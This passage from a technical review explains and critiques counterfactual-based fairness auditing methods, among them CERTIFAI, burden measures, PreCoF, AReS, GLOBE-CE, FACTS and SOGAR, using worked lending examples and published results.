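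Some related evidence comes from graph neural networks, where Dong and colleagues compared BIND with FairGNN. FairGNN trains a network while a second network tries to identify the protected attribute from the first one's internal representations, and the first is trained to make this as hard as possible. The protected attribute was race in both the Income and Recidivism datasets. On Income, FairGNN reduced the parity gap from 25.9 to 12.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. On Recidivism, the gap fell only from 7.5 to 7.3 points. Internal traces of race may therefore account for much of the gap on Income but little of the gap on Recidivism. However, FairGNN trains a new model instead of examining an existing one, and it may have removed other useful information on Income or failed to remove the traces of race on Recidivism.

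Auditors have another reason to ask for more than query access, because an organisation can make query-based explanations understate how much its model relies on a protected attribute. Inspecting the model's internals provides a separate check, as long as the organisation hands over the model it uses to make decisions.

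## Individual explanations summed over groups

An auditor with only query access can find the smallest change that would reverse each applicant's refusal. To compare groups, the auditor has to combine those results. Three entries in the 2024 table do this for classifiers. CERTIFAI and accuracy-weighted burden average people's distances from a favourable decision, while PreCoF counts the features whose change could reverse a refusal.

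### Coverage and level of fairness

All three methods turn local explanations into statements about groups, so it is easy to mix up coverage (how many decisions an explanation describes) with level (whether the standard of fairness is for individuals or groups). Every combination is possible:

| | Individual standard | Group standard |
|---|---|---|
| Local explanation | "You would have got the loan if you had belonged to the other group." | "Your refusal adds 0.1 to the parity gap." |
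| Global explanation | "Thirteen refused women would have got the loan as men." | "Refused applicants fall short by 7 on average in one group and 3 in the other." |

### How CERTIFAI measures burden

In each round of its genetic search, CERTIFAI ranks candidate records by fitness, which is 1 divided by the distance from the person's own record. It then randomly changes some values in the fittest candidates (mutation) and swaps values between them (crossover). Finally, it discards any new candidate that the model rejects.

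For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 22, two early candidates might be an income of 45 with a debt of 24, and an income of 48 with a debt of 22. Their distances from the applicant, measured by the total amount changed, are 7 and 8. Crossover could combine the income of 45 with the debt of 22, which is 5 away and still gets the loan. A mutation that lowers the income to 42 would then reach the true minimum distance of 2.

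A search that stops too early would return 5 instead. It can never return less than 2, because it keeps only records the model approves. Errors therefore always exaggerate the distance, and if the search works less well for one group, that group will seem further from approval than it is.

Real records mix numbers with categories, so Sharma and colleagues combine two kinds of distance:

$$d(x,c) = \frac{n_{con}}{n}\,\text{NormAbs}(x,c) + \frac{n_{cat}}{n}\,\text{SimpMat}(x,c)$$

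Here $n_{con}$ of the $n$ features are numerical and $n_{cat}$ are categorical. NormAbs divides each numerical difference by a typical spread for that feature and adds up the results, and SimpMat measures how many categorical features differ. Users can also restrict a feature to a range or hold it fixed.

A group's burden is the average distance for its refused members. Using the shortfall as the distance in the lending example, the burden is 42/6 = 7 for the protected group and 12/4 = 3 for the comparison group.

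Sharma and colleagues tested CERTIFAI on the Adult data with a neural network, using 1,000 candidates and 500 generations. Among people with an unfavourable prediction, the burden was higher for Black people and for those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups. They also looked for unfairness to individuals by running the search twice for each of 100 people, once with race or gender fixed and once with it free to change. In the three cases they published, one person's fitness rose from 0.63 to 0.87 when race could change, which means the distance fell from about 1.59 to 1.15. Another's rose from 0.41 to 0.62 when gender could change, and the third's stayed at 0.81. Three cases don't show how common such unfairness is, and two runs of a random search can differ by chance.

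The model's reported test accuracy on Adult is another reason for caution. It was 99.2%, while a tuned random forest in the PreCoF study reached about 86% on the same task. A difference that large suggests an error in training or testing.

### When burden and the parity gap disagree

Sharma and colleagues left the comparison with older fairness measures to future work. *Bursting the Burden Bubble?* (van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison using two synthetic datasets of 80 points each and a sample of 1,000 credit card users in Taiwan.

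| Data | Groups | Favourable decisions | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, A | 0 and 1 | 50.0% and 50.0% | 11.6 and 4.65 |
| Invented, B | 0 and 1 | 57.1% and 66.7% | 3.31 and 11.0 |
| Taiwan | Women and men | 96.7% and 94.8% | 1.38 and 0.94 |

In dataset A, the parity gap is zero, but group 0 has more than twice the burden of group 1. In dataset B, group 0 gets fewer favourable decisions but group 1 has the higher burden, so a different group is worse off under each measure. The researchers built both datasets to produce these results, so the examples show that the measures can conflict, but not that they commonly do.

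The Taiwanese result is weaker than the sample size suggests. At those approval rates, the model refused between 33 and 52 of the 1,000 people, so each average covers a few dozen people at most. The researchers warn that the difference might be a measurement error, because they couldn't check the quality of the counterfactuals. They kept the sample small because finding a single counterfactual can take minutes.

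Burden can also rise when a lender treats a group better. Suppose the invented lender approves the two protected applicants with shortfalls of 2 and 4, both of whom are creditworthy. The parity gap falls to zero, but the four who remain refused have shortfalls of 6, 8, 10 and 12, so the group's burden rises from 7 to 9. Averaging over all ten members, with a distance of zero for anyone approved, avoids this problem because the figure falls from 4.2 to 3.6. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe burden as an average over "all members of the group under consideration", which could mean either calculation. An auditor needs to state which one a published figure uses.

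### Counting only wrongful refusals

Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, combined distance with the rate of wrongful refusals. Their normalised accuracy-weighted burden for a group $G$ is

$$\text{NAWB}_G = \frac{\sum_{i \in FN_G} d(x_i, x_i')}{L \cdot |\{i \in G : y_i = 1\}|}$$

where $FN_G$ contains the members who merit a favourable decision but don't get one, $x_i'$ is a person's counterfactual, $L$ is the number of features and the last term counts everyone in the group who merits a favourable decision.

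The protected group has five creditworthy applicants, two of whom were wrongly refused, with shortfalls of 2 and 4. With two features and unnormalised distances, the group's score is 6/(2 × 5) = 0.6. The comparison group has one wrongly refused applicant, also among five creditworthy ones, with a shortfall of 1, so its score is 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1. The score also equals the rate of wrongful refusals times their average distance, divided by the number of features, which for the protected group is 0.4 × 3 / 2. Approving the protected group's two wrongly refused applicants would bring its score to zero, so this measure improves in the case where ordinary burden gets worse.

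The formula leaves out correctly refused people because it extends the equal-opportunity gap, which concerns only those who merit a favourable decision. Pitoura and colleagues explain in their course that counterfactuals for everyone refused by a model help explain a parity gap, while counterfactuals for only the wrongly refused help explain an equal-opportunity gap. Sharma and colleagues say that in their experiments with the Adult dataset they considered only people whose predictions were correct. If they also applied this filter when measuring burden, they left out the wrongly refused, who are the only people the weighted measure counts.

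Like the equal-opportunity gap, the weighted measure depends on a trustworthy record of merit. It also uses fewer people. The comparison group's score of 0.1 comes from a single applicant, and if that applicant's shortfall had been 5, the score would have been 0.5, almost as high as the protected group's.

### Which features change

Neither version of burden identifies what keeps a group from approval. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, ignored distance and compared the features that appear in each group's counterfactuals. They distinguished explicit bias, where a model uses the protected attribute directly, from implicit bias, where neutral features put the protected group at a disadvantage. (Kavouras and colleagues use "implicit" differently, for the difficulty of reversing a decision.)

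To find explicit bias, PreCoF takes a model trained with the protected attribute and counts the refused people whose decision would be reversed if only that attribute changed. To find implicit bias, it removes the attribute and trains a new model. It then takes each refused person and changes one feature at a time, trying a fixed set of common or evenly spread values. The score for feature $j$ is

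$$\text{PreCoF}(j) = \text{CoF}(j, \text{protected}) - \text{CoF}(j, \text{comparison})$$

where CoF is the share of a group's refused members who would get a favourable decision if only $j$ changed.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with five boys and five girls. A model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts failure for four girls, all from School 2 with a high IQ, so changing school would reverse the prediction for every one of them. It also predicts failure for three boys. Changing school would be enough for one, changing IQ would be enough for another, and the third would need both. School therefore scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A search for features correlated with gender would have picked hobby, which has the closest association, but hobby scores zero because the model doesn't use it.

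They then trained random forests on five datasets. The table below shows the parity gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the gap after the researchers also removed the highest-scoring feature.

| Dataset and groups | Explicit bias | Highest-scoring feature | Gap with protected attribute | Gap without it | Gap without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women, men | Against 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
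| Young offenders in Catalonia: foreigners, locals | Against 7 foreigners, 0 locals | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Crime in American communities: Black, other | None | Births to never-married parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| School grades: girls, boys | Against 0 girls, 3 boys | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law admission: non-white, white | Against 45 non-white, 3 white people | Admission test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

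In the school grades data, girls had higher average grades than boys, but more of them attended the school with lower grades, and the model relied heavily on school. Information about gender had partly offset the effect of school, so removing it almost tripled the gap. An auditor who looked only for explicit bias would have concluded that the model was unfair to boys.

Some other results are less clear. The model for American communities never predicted high crime in a community outside the Black group, so there were no counterfactuals to compare. For Catalonia, the reported gap is 11.9 points, but the favourable rates printed beside it differ by only 6.0, so one of the figures must be wrong. In the Adult data, removing marital status hardly helped, probably because a separate feature for family relationships still identified husbands.

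PreCoF also works poorly when the protected group has a much higher burden (is much further from a favourable prediction), because it considers only single changes. Among COMPAS defendants with unfavourable predictions, African-Americans were further from the decision boundary, so one change was less often enough to reverse their predictions. As a result, every feature appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who weren't African-American.

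The scores can also fail to show which feature holds applicants back. Every applicant the invented lender refused could get a loan with a high enough income, so income appears in 100% of explanations for both groups and scores zero. Suppose three of the six refused protected applicants earn less than 20, while everyone refused in the comparison group earns at least 20. Paying off all their debt would help every refused applicant except those three. Debt then scores 50% − 100% = −50%, even though low income holds those three back.

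### What the averages conceal

Even with a perfect search, the result depends on the chosen distance. Suppose the lender's auditor measures each shortfall as a percentage of the applicant's income. If the refused protected applicants all earn 70 and the refused comparison applicants all earn 20, the burdens become 10% and 15%, and the comparison group seems worse off. Counting only distance also ignores how many features must change. As *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) points out, CERTIFAI's fitness function has no term for this, so small changes to ten features can score better than a slightly larger change to one. Distance also doesn't capture how changing one feature affects others, which requires causal knowledge.

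*FACEGroup* (2024) points out that an average can also hide differences within a group. If the protected applicants with shortfalls of 2, 4 and 6 are over 30 and those with 8, 10 and 12 are younger, the burden of 7 is the average of 4 for the older applicants and 10 for the younger ones. Sharma and colleagues note that burden can be calculated for any combination of features, so an auditor could calculate it separately for each age group, though each average would then cover fewer people.

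Ties cause more trouble for counts of features than for burden. If a search returns an income change for one group and an equally near debt change for the other, counting features would produce a false difference between the groups. A developer could even hide bias by choosing among the tied explanations. Goethals and colleagues therefore check every feature, and they consider only single-feature changes so that the search can be complete.

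Some counterfactuals describe changes nobody could make. In a test on diabetes risk, CERTIFAI suggested that one person lower their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1 and that another change their age from 34 to 44. With limits on the features, it suggested lower glucose levels instead. *Subgroup fairness based on shared counterfactuals* (Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that burden is meaningless if people can't make the changes, and requires someone to specify which features can change and in which direction. Goethals and colleagues take the opposite view for PreCoF. If all the men in a dataset are tall, all the women are short and a hiring model favours height, a rule against unrealistic changes would prevent PreCoF from finding that height is the problem. Both positions make sense, because burden is meant to measure people's effort and PreCoF is meant to reveal what a model uses.

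### How stable the measures are

Recent evidence suggests that burden depends heavily on how the counterfactuals are chosen. Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues calculated an unnormalised version of the weighted burden on six datasets with a system called CounterFair. One of its settings balances short distances against having many people share a counterfactual. On the German credit data, women had the higher weighted burden when CounterFair considered only distance, but the comparison between the sexes differed at the other two settings. Only 8 women and 28 men were wrongly refused, so assigning a few of them different counterfactuals could have a large effect.

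CounterFair can also choose counterfactuals to equalise the weighted burden across groups, and it did so on all six datasets without changing the models. The invented lender could do the same by advising comparison applicants to improve by an average of 7 when 3 would be enough. Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues warn that this can hide a model's bias and recommend measuring burden with the nearest counterfactuals first. Any published burden depends partly on the method used to generate the counterfactuals, unless they are the nearest ones.

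The group with the longest average distance may also differ from the group most often wrongly given an unfavourable prediction. On COMPAS, the subgroup with the longest average distance was 24 Caucasian women, while African-American men made up 362 of the 568 people wrongly given an unfavourable prediction. In a student dataset, women's distances were almost double men's.

*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) reports a spread for each measurement of social burden, a related quantity. In one comparison, post-processing left the worst-off group with a burden of 4.96 ± 3.49 and a difference between groups of 0.61 ± 2.78. With a spread more than four times the difference, a single measurement would be nearly useless. Two other approaches gave much steadier burdens for the worst-off group, 4.56 ± 0.01 and 3.01 ± 0.32. The approach with the lower burden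 had the larger difference between groups, 0.85 against 0.03, so burdens can be nearly equal and still high.

### The disputed coverage codes

CERTIFAI, accuracy-weighted burden and PreCoF all generate counterfactuals for individual people and then combine the results. Yet Fragkathoulas and colleagues classify CERTIFAI and PreCoF as local and accuracy-weighted burden as global. The outputs they list partly explain the difference, since CERTIFAI's is "counterfactuals" and the weighted measure's is "burden". But they classify PreCoF as local even though its listed output, the most significant feature change, comes from comparing whole groups.

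A consistent rule would classify a method's coverage by what the user receives, and its level by whether its standard of fairness applies to individuals, groups or both. CERTIFAI gives users personal counterfactuals and group burdens, and tests fairness at each level. The weighted burden is calculated for a group and doesn't test whether one person was treated fairly. PreCoF can identify a person whose refusal depended on the protected attribute, and it also compares groups.

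| Entry | Published coverage | Coverage under the rule | Published level | Level under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFAI | Local | Both | Both | Both |
| Accuracy-weighted burden | Global | Global | Both | Group |
| PreCoF | Local | Both | Group | Both |

These changes would leave REFEREE as the only entry with purely local coverage. The totals for level would stay the same, because accuracy-weighted burden and PreCoF would swap codes. Coding coverage by how a method generates its explanations would make all three local, but it would give the same code to a method that sends each applicant a personal explanation and one that produces only a group average, even though a refused applicant can use only the personal explanation.

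## One explanation for a whole group

A group counterfactual is a single change, or a short set of rules, that would reverse the decision for many people. A bank could calculate a separate counterfactual for each of 10,000 refused applicants, but nobody could read them all, and the average distance between applicants and their counterfactuals doesn't show what anyone needs to change.

Suppose everyone whom the invented lender refused raised their income minus debt by 6. Three of the six in the protected group (those with shortfalls of 2, 4 and 6) would then get a loan, as would all four in the comparison group. These approval rates differ by 50 percentage points, but the gap would be very different for other sizes of improvement.

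| Improvement | Protected group | Comparison group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 42 |
| 5 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 67 |
| 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 50 |
| 8 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 33 |
| 12 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

With the same lending rule, an improvement of 5 makes the lender look worst and an improvement of 12 hides the disparity completely.

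### Length, coverage and cost

A fixed change must be large enough for the person furthest from approval. If everyone improves by 12, all ten get a loan, but someone with a shortfall of 1 makes twelve times the necessary effort. Using more rules reduces the effort required. Suppose again that the protected applicants with shortfalls of 2, 4 and 6 are over 30 and the other three are younger.

| Explanation | Rules | People approved | Average cost |
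|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone improves by 6 | 1 | 7 of 10 | 6 |
| Everyone improves by 12 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 12 |
| Comparison group 5, protected group 12 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 9.2 |
| Comparison group 5, older protected 6, younger protected 12 | 3 | 10 of 10 | 7.4 |
| Each person's own shortfall | 10 | 10 of 10 | 5.4 |

The methods below differ mainly in how they handle this trade-off.

### Two-level recourse sets

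Fragkathoulas and colleagues credit Rawal and Lakkaraju with introducing the problem of group counterfactuals. Rawal and Lakkaraju's method, AReS, uses two-level rules in which each inner rule pairs a current situation with a new one. For the lender, the outer rule might cover protected applicants under 30, and the inner rule might be "if debt is between 20 and 25, reduce it to between 5 and 10".

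AReS first collects combinations of feature values that are common in the data (at least 1% of records in the experiments). It builds candidate rules from them and searches for the set that maximises

$$\lambda_1(U_1 - \text{incorrect}) + \lambda_2\,\text{cover} + \lambda_3(U_3 - \text{difficulty}) + \lambda_4(U_4 - \text{size of change})$$

Here "incorrect" is the number of people whose prescribed change would not reverse the refusal, and "cover" is the number who match a rule. The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each term, and the constants $U$ keep the terms non-negative. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules, 10 subgroups and 7 conditions per rule.

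The difficulty of changing a feature comes from experts, who compare features two at a time. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons in which they judge feature $i$ harder to change than feature $j$, AReS finds costs $\beta$ that satisfy

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

If experts call income harder to change than the number of bank accounts in 73% of comparisons, income's difficulty score is higher by 1. The experiments used random numbers instead of experts' answers.

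The objective adds up difficulty over rules instead of people, so a demanding rule that 1,000 people must follow counts no more than an equally demanding one for 10 people. The search also has a weak guarantee, which with three constraints is a score of just under 19% of the best possible. From this, Rawal and Lakkaraju derive a limit on the share of refused people who get wrong advice, which works out at about 81%.

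In practice AReS did much better than that. The table shows the share of people with unfavourable predictions for whom its advice worked. The bail data cover 18,876 defendants.

| Model | COMPAS | German credit | Bail decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.4% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
| Random forest | 72.4% | 39.9% | 97.1% |
| Logistic regression | 99.5% | 99.6% | 100% |

Accuracy stopped rising at about 10 to 15 rules, which is still short enough to read.

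Later tests of AReS were less favourable. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, found that it worked for 51% of people with a neural network on COMPAS, and for between 2% and 31% on two credit datasets with many numerical features. They trained their own models and were promoting a rival method, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, benchmarked 14 methods and found that AReS's advice worked for only 17% of people on the Adult data.

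In Rawal and Lakkaraju's user study, 90% of the participants who saw AReS's rules noticed a racial bias and 70% described it correctly. Of those who saw averages of individual explanations, 20% noticed the bias and none described it correctly. The biased model in this test was a two-level recourse set, which gave AReS an advantage. With a biased logistic regression, 88.9% of participants in each condition noticed the bias. Every model in these tests was biased, so the results don't show how often the summaries would lead people to see a bias that isn't there.

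### One direction, different distances

Ley and colleagues dropped the requirement that everyone make the same change. GLOBE-CE gives a group one direction of change, $\delta$, and gives each member $j$ a personal distance $k_j$:

$$x'_j = x_j + k_j\,\delta$$

The direction "earn more" would get all ten of the lender's refused applicants a loan at an average cost of 5.4, the same average as giving each applicant a personal explanation. But "pay off debt" would not work for anyone who earns less than 20, because they would miss the threshold even with no debt.

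GLOBE-CE draws many random directions of equal length, checks how many people each would help, and keeps the one that helps the most. It then moves each person along that direction in small steps to find the shortest distance that reverses the decision. It can add directions for people the first one doesn't help. All of this requires only queries to the model, so the published classification of the method as black-box is correct. The published classification of its coverage as "global" is too narrow because the method also calculates a distance for each person.

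Categories need special treatment, since nobody can move part of the way from renting a home to owning one. GLOBE-CE represents a category as a list with a 1 for the person's current value and 0 for the others, adds $k\delta$ to the list, and picks the value with the largest total. Let $\Delta$ be the value that the direction favours most. A person with value $i$ switches to $\Delta$ once

$$k > \frac{1}{\delta_\Delta - \delta_i}$$

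Suppose the direction adds 0.6 for owning, 0.3 for living rent-free and 0.1 for renting. Renters become owners when $k$ passes 2, and people living rent-free when it passes 3.3. New rules therefore appear one at a time as the distance grows. In the German credit data, three rules about account status were enough for 81.2% of people, at an average cost of 1. Adding a rule about having a telephone and one about employment raised this to 93.9%, at an average cost of 1.12.

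Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS and with Fast AReS, their quicker version of AReS, which still prescribes fixed changes. These are the results for neural networks. A cost of 1 means changing a category or moving a numerical feature by a tenth of its range. HELOC is a dataset about credit secured on people's homes.

| Dataset | AReS: coverage, cost, time | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
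| COMPAS | 51%, 2.31, 101 s | 64%, 1.45, 32 s | 66%, 1.53, 7 s |
| German credit | 73%, 1.6, 2,712 s | 72%, 1.43, 13 s | 85%, 1.2, 2 s |
| Default credit | 7%, 1.0, 7,984 s | 99.8%, 4.2, 37 s | 98.5%, 1.3, 4 s |
| HELOC | 5%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 52%, 5.5, 109 s | 93%, 4.3, 5 s |

The default credit results show two separate problems with AReS. Its low coverage came from its search, since Fast AReS reached almost everyone while still using fixed changes. But fixed changes require everyone to move the same distance, which made the recourse cost of Fast AReS about three times that of GLOBE-CE.

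Low coverage can also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a method finds changes that would get loans for all four refused comparison applicants, but only for the protected applicants with shortfalls of 2 and 4. The average shortfall among the applicants it covers is 3 in both groups, so the comparison shows no disparity. Ley and colleagues show that recommending larger changes than necessary can also hide a disparity or create a false one.

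In a user study of 16 machine learning practitioners, eight used AReS and eight used GLOBE-CE. For one model, the rules required more of women, but nine in ten refused women needed only the easy change, while nine in ten refused men needed a harder one. The model therefore made recourse harder for men overall. Seven of the eight AReS users thought they saw a bias, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight GLOBE-CE users described it correctly, because they could also see how many people each rule applied to. With a second model, four GLOBE-CE users and no AReS users described the bias correctly. The groups were tiny, but the first result suggests that a list of rules can mislead people if it doesn't show how many people need each one.

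### How FACTS for subgroups searches

Kavouras and colleagues designed FACTS to find the subgroups with the largest disparities, which neither AReS nor GLOBE-CE specifically looks for. FACTS uses frequent-itemset mining, a technique that shops use to find products people often buy together. In FACTS, an itemset is a combination of features, such as "married, full-time, clerical", and the search keeps combinations that cover at least 1% of the refused members of each group.

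For each subgroup, the method tests only actions that change features in the subgroup's description. Everyone in the subgroup starts from the same values of those features and makes the same change, so a badly chosen cost can't favour one group over the other. But the method may report "no recourse" only because the description is short. If the description doesn't mention education, for example, the method never tests whether more education would help the subgroup's members.

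In the lending example, an improvement of 6 has an effectiveness (the share of people for whom it works) of 0.5 for the protected group and 1 for the comparison group. The criterion of equal effectiveness compares the best action for each group:

$$\max_{a \in A} \text{eff}(a, G_{\text{protected}}) = \max_{a \in A} \text{eff}(a, G_{\text{comparison}})$$

If 6 is the largest improvement in the list of actions $A$, the lender fails with a score of 0.5. If the list also includes 12, both sides equal 1 and the lender passes. Kavouras and colleagues address this dependence on $A$ with a version that limits cost. With a limit of 6, the lender fails again.

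This formula applies one action to everyone in a group. Another version lets each person choose whichever action works for them, and the two can give different results. In an example from Kavouras and colleagues, employees of two races face the same personal costs of promotion, but a single training programme would help two-thirds of one group and nobody in the other.

Equal choice of recourse counts the actions that work for at least a share $\phi$ of each group:

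$$|\{a \in A : \text{eff}(a, G_{\text{protected}}) \geq \phi\}| = |\{a \in A : \text{eff}(a, G_{\text{comparison}}) \geq \phi\}|$$

Suppose the list contains improvements of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and $\phi$ is 0.7. Two of them (10 and 12) are effective enough for the protected group and five (4 through 12) for the comparison group, so the score is 3. This criterion doesn't require cost estimates, but it depends on how finely the list divides the possible actions. Adding improvements of 5 and 7 would raise the score to 5 without any change in the lender's behaviour.

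In the Adult data, for example, an action counted as sufficiently effective if it worked for at least 70% of a group. Among white, married, full-time clerical workers in private companies, men had six more such actions than women. Most of these six were variations on becoming a manager or working longer hours, and all but one worked for exactly 70% of the men.

Each criterion ranks the subgroups differently. The clerical subgroup came first for equal choice but 10,063rd for equal effectiveness, where the difference was only 0.04 percentage points. When Kavouras and colleagues compared the easiest action that would work for 30% of each group, 1,673 subgroups tied for first place, so an auditor would have little idea where to start.

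### Chance findings

The search produced 12,880 subgroups from 10,205 people in the Adult data, and 995 subgroups from 745 people in COMPAS. With so many subgroups, some will show large differences by chance. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a 5% significance test on each of the 12,880 subgroups would flag about 644 of them as unfair.

Two of the published COMPAS findings are especially fragile. The printed percentages imply the following numbers of people.

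| Subgroup and change | Caucasian | African-American | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour charge, one other juvenile offence: remove the offence | 3 of 7 | 5 of 18 | Infinite |
| Men over 45, felony charge, no juvenile record: reduce the charge to a misdemeanour | 1 of 14 | 0 of 31 | Infinite |

Each subgroup ranked first on one of the criteria. The first score is infinite because 5 of 18 is just below a 30% threshold, and one more success would have removed the disparity. The second score depends on a single person, and if one success were assigned at random among the 45 people, it would go to someone in the smaller group 31% of the time.

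Kavouras and colleagues do provide a significance test for one criterion, which compares the groups at every possible cost limit. With $n_0$ and $n_1$ people in the two groups, the largest difference must reach

$$\sqrt{-\ln\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)\frac{n_0+n_1}{2n_0n_1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For 7 and 18 people and a risk of 5%, the required difference is 0.60, and the actual difference was 0.15. But this test doesn't account for the number of subgroups. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 995 tests, the required difference for this subgroup would be more than 1, so no result could ever be significant.

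Some of the findings are probably real. Among the most unfair tenth of the Adult subgroups, ranked by equal effectiveness, women were at a disadvantage in 1,040 and men in only 39. Chance alone would probably have produced a more even split, although many of these subgroups contain the same people. When subgroups were ranked by average cost among those who could achieve recourse, the counts were 565 for women and 540 for men, which shows no clear overall direction.

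An auditor could search half of the records and retest the highest-ranked subgroups on the other half. Raising the minimum subgroup size would also help, but would hide small subgroups. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can miss real biases or report nonexistent ones, and recommend running it several times with different settings. Repeated runs can expose unstable results, as long as the auditor reports all of them and not only the most striking.

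### Newer methods

Several recent methods handle more kinds of data or need less access to the model. *COMRECGC* (2025) searches for a small set of shared changes that covers as many graphs as possible. *GALACTIC* (2026) addresses clustering rather than classification, explaining how whole clusters of time series could shift into other clusters. *DISCOVER* (2026) changes a whole distribution of inputs. Unlike an earlier solver, it doesn't need gradients, so it also works with decision trees. *FACEGroup* (2024) adds constraints on which changes are feasible, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) generates fair recourse instead of only auditing it.

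Other researchers have tried to improve the trade-off. In 2024, Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe treated the search for a few shared actions as an exact optimisation problem, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). *GLANCE* (2024), from the team behind the subgroup method FACTS, starts with clusters of similar people, proposes actions for each cluster, and merges clusters that are alike or need similar changes. On HELOC, one version with eight actions worked for 96% of people at an average cost of 24.9, while another worked for 80% at a cost of 8.0. Furman and colleagues found that GLANCE succeeded about as often as methods that treat each person separately. However, its shared changes gave people at the edges of a cluster less realistic profiles.

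Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, avoid choosing one compromise in advance. Their method, SOGAR, divides refused people with a small decision tree and assigns one action to each branch. It finds every tree, within set limits on size, for which no other tree has a lower cost without more failures, or fewer failures without a higher cost. An auditor can then choose among them. The cost of an action $a$ for a person $x$ is the largest change in percentile for any feature:

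$$c(a,x) = \max_j |Q_j(a(x)_j) - Q_j(x_j)|$$

where $Q_j$ converts a value of feature $j$ into a percentile. Moving from the 30th to the 50th percentile of income costs 0.2. These are the results for a model built from many decision trees.

| Method | German credit: cost, failures | Adult: cost, failures |
|---|---|---|
| AReS | 0.19, 65% | No result within an hour |
| GLOBE-CE | 0.91, 23% | 0.97, 0% |
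| GLANCE | 0.52, under 1% | 0.93, under 1% |
| SOGAR | 0.11, 3% | 0.35, 17% |

The comparison favours SOGAR because it uses the cost measure that SOGAR minimises. That measure ignores how many features change, so moving three features by 20 percentiles counts the same as moving one by 20. SOGAR took about 20 minutes on the Adult dataset, while GLANCE took 32 seconds, and SOGAR may run out of memory on very large datasets.

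Chatzis and colleagues then used SOGAR to compare men and women in the Adult data. The model gave unfavourable predictions to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. They report a ratio of 0.64, below the four-fifths threshold often used to flag discrimination, but they calculated it from the rates of unfavourable predictions. The four-fifths rule compares the rates of favourable predictions, which gives a ratio of 0.30.

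SOGAR produced 4,142 summaries. The sum of cost and failure rate was higher for women in 96.4% of them, and the average gap across all the summaries was 0.093. The summaries aren't independent evidence, because they all describe the same people and model, but the gap was almost as large on new data, at 0.081. Each branch also had to contain at least 500 people, which makes chance findings less likely than in subgroups of seven. The gap was widest for summaries with moderate costs and failure rates and narrowest at the extremes, including the high-cost, low-failure summaries that GLOBE-CE and GLANCE tend to produce. An auditor who relied on either method alone could therefore underestimate the disparity, just as one who tested only an improvement of 12 would find nothing wrong with the invented lender.

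## Diagnosing where a disparity comes from

Comparing the changes rejected men and women would need to be approved can reveal a disparity, but it doesn't show how much each source contributes. The invented lender's parity gap is 0.2, and its owner might want to know how much of that comes from income and how much from debt. Removing one feature at a time doesn't give those amounts, because the effects of the two features overlap.

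### Dividing a gap among features

If every applicant kept their own income but got the debt of a randomly chosen applicant from either group, debt would have no connection with group membership, so any remaining gap would come from income. Suppose this gap is 0.15, and that keeping real debts but randomizing incomes leaves a gap of 0.10. These add up to 0.25, more than the actual gap of 0.20, because either income or debt alone would be enough for the lender to refuse some protected applicants.

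Shapley values handle the overlap by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Debt first | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.075 |

For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big( v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi) \Big)$$

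Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the features, $B_\pi$ is the set of features before $i$ in $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the result when only the features in $S$ keep their real values.

Researchers usually let $v$ be a model's prediction for one person, so that the Shapley values explain that prediction. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, replaced it with a measure of unfairness. They give each person's prediction a sign and a weight that depend on the person's group:

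$$g_a(x) = f(x) \cdot \frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability of a favourable decision, $a$ is 0 for the comparison group and 1 for the protected group, and $p(a)$ is that group's share of the population. The lender's two groups are equally large, so an approval counts as +2 in the comparison group and −2 in the protected group. Averaging over all 20 applicants gives (6 × 2 − 4 × 2)/20 = 0.2, which is the parity gap. When every feature is random, the groups have the same average prediction and $v$ is zero. The contributions therefore add up to the whole gap. With other weights, the same method divides the equal-opportunity gap.

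Begley and colleagues compute Shapley values by querying only the existing model with altered records, so the 2024 table is correct to code their method as black-box, even though Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe Shapley values as requiring a new model for every subset of features. Two other codes in the row are less accurate. "Base rates" leaves out the equal-opportunity version, and the coverage code, "both", is generous because Begley and colleagues consider the values for single people less relevant to gaps between groups.

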